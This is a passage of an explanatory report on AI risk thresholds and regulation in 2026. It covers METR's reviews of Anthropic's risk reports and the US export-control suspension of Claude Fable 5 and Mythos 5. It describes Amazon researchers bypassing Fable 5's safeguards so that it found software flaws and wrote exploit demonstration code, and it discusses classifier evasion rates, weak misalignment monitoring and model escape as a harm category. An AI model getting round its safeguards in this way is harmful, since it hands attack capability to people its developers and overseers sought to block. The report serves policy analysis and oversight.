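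METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

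If current models are safe because they are well aligned, the next model may be safe for the same reason. But if they are safe because they can't do much harm, the verdict will stop holding at some unknown point as models become more capable.

The review was a fairly limited check. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR kept its conclusions.

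METR had previously agreed with a risk assessment's conclusion while criticizing its evidence. Anthropic's February report said there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models would automate research and development, partly based on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) objected that the survey was small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such work.

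For AI research, Anthropic has a numerical threshold, which is progress at twice the pace it had before AI began to speed it up. In its August report, the company announced that it had revised this threshold and judged, with reduced confidence, that its models hadn't reached it. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

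A number doesn't settle an argument if nobody can measure what it refers to. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would have gone without AI, or the crashes that Waymo avoided, though Waymo can at least compare itself with other drivers.

METR had much better access for the November work, but readers didn't. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions about risk and a list of the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. This is uncertainty absorption by contract, since the public gets METR's conclusions without most of the key evidence and has to decide how far to trust METR.

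### How outsiders graded the companies' frameworks

Companies set out their thresholds and safeguards in documents they call safety frameworks, and twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to the novelty of the problem.

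All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. Several measured their risk against competitors' models, which could allow them all to lower their standards together.

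The graders belong to SaferAI, which also developed the six-step method, so it isn't surprising that they deduct marks for unquantified risk. They graded what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The scores on audit and executive responsibility are harder to dismiss, because other industries solved those problems long ago and solving them doesn't require advances in the science of AI.

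Ziosi and colleagues write that most formal standards for managing AI risk predate general-purpose models, and that frontier developers' current practices often depart from established risk management or may even undermine it.

### The rules in Europe, California and New York

Lawmakers have so far mostly required companies to have frameworks and follow them. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, completed in July 2025, and sending the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm, define measurable tiers of risk based at least partly on what a model can do, and go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. They can give the estimate in words,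 and each company proposes its own tiers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds they use to spot dangerous capabilities. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, builds on the Californian law but takes effect on 1 January 2027.

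All three contain numbers, and the table shows what the main ones measure.

| Rule | Number | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ calculations | Computing power used in training, above which the law presumes systemic risk |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ calculations | Computing power used in training, above which the law applies |
| SB 53 | $500 million a year | Revenue above which a developer counts as large |
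| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Size of harm from one incident that counts as catastrophic |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Time allowed for reporting an incident |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Time allowed for reporting an incident |

Computing power is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Its main advantage is that a company knows how much it will use before training a model. But a developer that achieves the same capability with less computing power can fall below the threshold even though its model is no safer.

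The 50-death figure in California's SB 53 comes closest to a risk threshold. Aviation's rule pairs a level of severity with a limit on probability, but SB 53 specifies only the severity. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of such a catastrophe, and lawyers could disagree about whether a chance of one in 100, or one in 100,000, is material. A company could set the missing limit by writing a probability into its own framework.

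AI companies have a reason not to state a probability of harm in their risk thresholds. Stelling and colleagues point out that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and that what counts as a violation is unclear. A promise to pause development at a stated probability of harm is much easier to enforce than a promise to pause "as appropriate". Each fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered, so the incentive to be vague may be weak. Viscusi's finding that mock jurors punish companies for putting risk calculations on paper suggests another reason to avoid stating a probability. Lawmakers could remove the incentive to be vague by requiring every framework to include a probability, or by fining companies that have no measurable threshold.

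None of the three requires a developer to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, whereas Waymo needs approval before it carries passengers in a new area. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 gives California no such power, and the US government used an export-control order to stop two frontier models in 2026.

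## How the US government stopped and restored two frontier models in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that seem dangerous). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

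On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, now required an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

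The government had no licensing system for AI models. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick's letter relied instead on older export law, which covers civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Under that law, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, can send one company an "is informed" letter that requires it to apply for a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

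### What officials had to go on

Officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could use the flaw.

The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relies heavily on administration officials, reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyberattack abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says the bypass exposed nothing that only Mythos could do. It gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration.

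This comparison is the best public evidence about the danger, and anyone who has Amazon's report could repeat it. But the comparison covers only the flaws in that report, and a bypass that works for easy tasks might also work for harder ones. Amazon told Fox Business that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments.

Anthropic's conduct also affected the decision. In Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the order, an administration official said the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Officials also claimed the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The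 source said that in their first call, officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes but gave no details. The accounts conflict, and all of them come from unnamed people.

A developer's conduct is reasonable evidence about some risks. A company that is slow to fix one bypass will probably be slow to fix the next, so the same flaw is more dangerous in its model. But the company's conduct isn't evidence about how much damage the bypass could do, which was the main point in dispute.

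The official who spoke to Axios also said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. On this view, the risk depended on the government's defences as well as on the models, and the order gave the government time to improve those defences.

### No published estimate and no stated limit

The department didn't publish estimates of the probability of harm, the likely damage or the number of people who might misuse the models. Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reposted by NewsTimes (2026).

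Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), when lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing the risks was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a separate part of the Commerce Department. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval.

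The department also did not state a criterion for acceptable risk. The export rule refers to an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, which is about as vague as California's "unreasonable risk" for driverless cars. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The members asked what technical tests the department had relied on, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade it to lift the controls.

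Anthropic offered a criterion when it argued that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed". This resembles the European transport principle that a new system may add no more risk than the state of the art. If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5 met this criterion. Officials seem to have applied a much stricter one, closer to requiring no known way past the safeguards until they were ready, but they never wrote it down.

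### The case for acting within hours

The expected-harm threshold, R/(A + R), applies here too, where A is the harm from leaving a dangerous model available and R is the harm from a needless pause. Suppose a pause of a few weeks costs $200 million, and attackers with Mythos-level abilities would do $10 billion of damage (both figures are invented). Pausing then has the lower expected harm if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 2%. One alarming report from a credible company could easily raise the estimate above that, especially if the developer has refused to pause, and there would be little point in waiting for a full review while attackers might already be using the model.

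Kessler also argued that the order would influence other developers, who now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary scheme. Several sources told Fox Business that officials had warned Anthropic that its launch would be the first test of the 2 June order.

Anthropic objected that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The formula can account for this objection if A includes only the damage that attackers couldn't do with other available models. If that extra damage is $100 million instead of $10 billion, the threshold rises from 2% to 67%, and a report of a narrow bypass falls far short of it.

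The decision therefore depends mostly on whether the bypass gave attackers Mythos-level abilities or ones they could get elsewhere. Testers can check this, and Anthropic did so and published its findings. The government has not published its own evaluation, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had contrary evidence or hadn't yet made the comparison when they sent the letter.

The bypass is a weaker reason for stopping Mythos 5, because that model had fewer safeguards to get past and only chosen partners could use it. But the official who spoke to Axios referred to a bypass of Mythos, so the administration may have had different information or the names may have been mixed up.

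### Arbitrary, and harmful to defenders?

Many critics objected to the procedure more than to the decision. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. A Harvard Law Review blog essay called the order a "secret letter issued without warning" and pointed out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's prompt.

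OpenAI's experience supports the complaint about uneven rules. DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI said the government reviews of its model were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic, however, faced a licence requirement rather than a request. The models or the companies' responses may justify the difference, but nobody outside the government can check without published criteria.

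The order also took tools from people who defend computer systems. Anthropic says defenders use the abilities described in the Amazon report every day. But if weaker models could do the same work, defenders could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout. Their main loss was the work that only Mythos could do. Its partners went without it for at least two weeks, and attackers may have found some of the flaws the partners would have fixed in that time. There is no public count of the flaws defenders missed, so the harm from the pause has not been measured, and neither has the risk that prompted it.

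Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost service too, even if all their staff were American. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the episode permanently damaged relations with allies and American technology's reputation for reliability. He still thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, but only through a formal procedure that the company can quickly challenge in court.

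### What brought the models back

Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, presumably the risk that they would reach the wrong users. He said his department had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The publicly known changes between the order and its withdrawal were that Anthropic added a classifier, CAISI tested the safeguards, and Anthropic made new commitments to the government.

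| Change | What somebody measured | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | How often it blocks the technique in Amazon's report | More than 99% of cases |
| Harmless requests that the classifier blocks | Anthropic gave no figure | They increased during routine coding |
| CAISI's tests of the old and new safeguards | Results not published | Anthropic's summary that CAISI finds both "extraordinarily strong" |
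| BIS's evaluation of diversion risks | No measure published | The conclusion |
| Commitments to share models and information | Nothing to measure yet | A list, without amounts or dates |

The 99% is the only performance figure, and it applies to a single technique, so it doesn't cover techniques invented later. Anthropic did not say how many attempts it was based on. The figure is also a rate per attempt, and attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 69 times would have an even chance of at least one success. Anthropic responds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it monitors use to catch people who keep trying.

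The classifier could also block many harmless requests. Suppose that 100 out of a million coding requests are dangerous, and that the classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. It would then block 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but when real attacks are rare, even a filter that catches nearly all of them can be wrong about nearly everything it blocks. Anthropic reduces the disruption by sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, though from a weaker model.

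According to Anthropic, CAISI's verdict covers both the new safeguards and those Fable 5 had on 12 June. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, general weakness can't have been the reason for the order. Officials may have wanted that particular gap closed however good the rest was, or they may have cared more about the company's cooperation and their own preparations. The public record is consistent with all of these explanations.

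Anthropic committed to give the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. These commitments should make the next decision better informed, but they did not make Fable 5 safer in June.

In its post, Anthropic also noted that there was no agreed way to rate the severity of a bypass. It began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The scores would work somewhat like the severity classes in aviation, and a regulator could attach a required response to each level. The weakness is that scores on the first criterion fall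 as existing tools improve, so a bypass that scores high today could score low in a year even though it would do as much damage.

### A voluntary accord and outside auditors

After June, the executive order's voluntary scheme remained the official route for reviewing models, but the government kept its framework confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, a group of advocates urged President Trump to publish it.

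On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

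The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced some after meeting the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

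Under the accord, each company still decides whether to release a model. The board committee checks whether the company is following the accord, not whether a model is safe enough. An auditor could find that a company has good controls and follows them all, but would still have no agreed level of risk to compare the result with. The accord also doesn't settle what happens when officials and a developer disagree, as they did in June.

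### The leaked bill

A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give a court the decision to halt an AI model. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 37-page text that was last edited on the day of the accord and does not mention the company. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then confirmed that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices.

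To have a model suspended under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington that the model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The court could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June controls lasted.

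| | Who decides | Who has to prove something | Stated level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Commerce Department | Anthropic, after the order | None |
| September accord | Each company | Each company, to its auditor and board | None |
| Leaked bill | A federal court | Commerce Department, before the order | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |

The June order would probably have failed this test on the evidence now public. Commerce would have needed to link an imminent catastrophe to a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, revealed known, minor flaws. If officials had stronger evidence, they would have had to show it to a judge, which would have been an improvement on a letter that gave no reasons.

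Critics think the bar is far too high. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the bill doesn't tell the court to consider the harm to the public from leaving the model available. In the expected-harm formula, the court would be counting R and leaving out A. A sensible judge would probably weigh both anyway, but a developer's lawyers could point to the wording.

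The numbers come from California's SB 53, which also specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, and the draft adds that the risk must be imminent. Suppose one model has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage in the next year, and another is certain to cause $900 million next week. The expected losses are similar, at $1 billion and $900 million. The government could fail to stop either model, because a judge might well find that a 2% chance over a year isn't imminent, and the certain loss is below the threshold. Cimino defended the threshold as existing law but said it was probably time to re-evaluate it.

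He also compared the court procedure with how the law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo, and that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary order without first notifying the company. California's freeway ban on Waymo follows the sequence Mowshowitz prefers, in which the agency acts at once and the company gets a prompt hearing.

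Independent evaluators would assess the models every 180 days and would have to report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours. The developer would pay them, though the payment couldn't depend on the result, and they could certify themselves as qualified. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects them to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require licences for evaluators. The accord has the same weakness, since each company hires its own auditor.

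Anthropic said it would revise the draft's wording on which state laws the bill would override. A larger uncertainty is whether the bill would prevent another order like the one in June. Stanciuc reports that the draft bars every other agency and official from suspending a model. Cimino says it doesn't replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, officials who doubted they could convince a court could send another letter instead of going to court.
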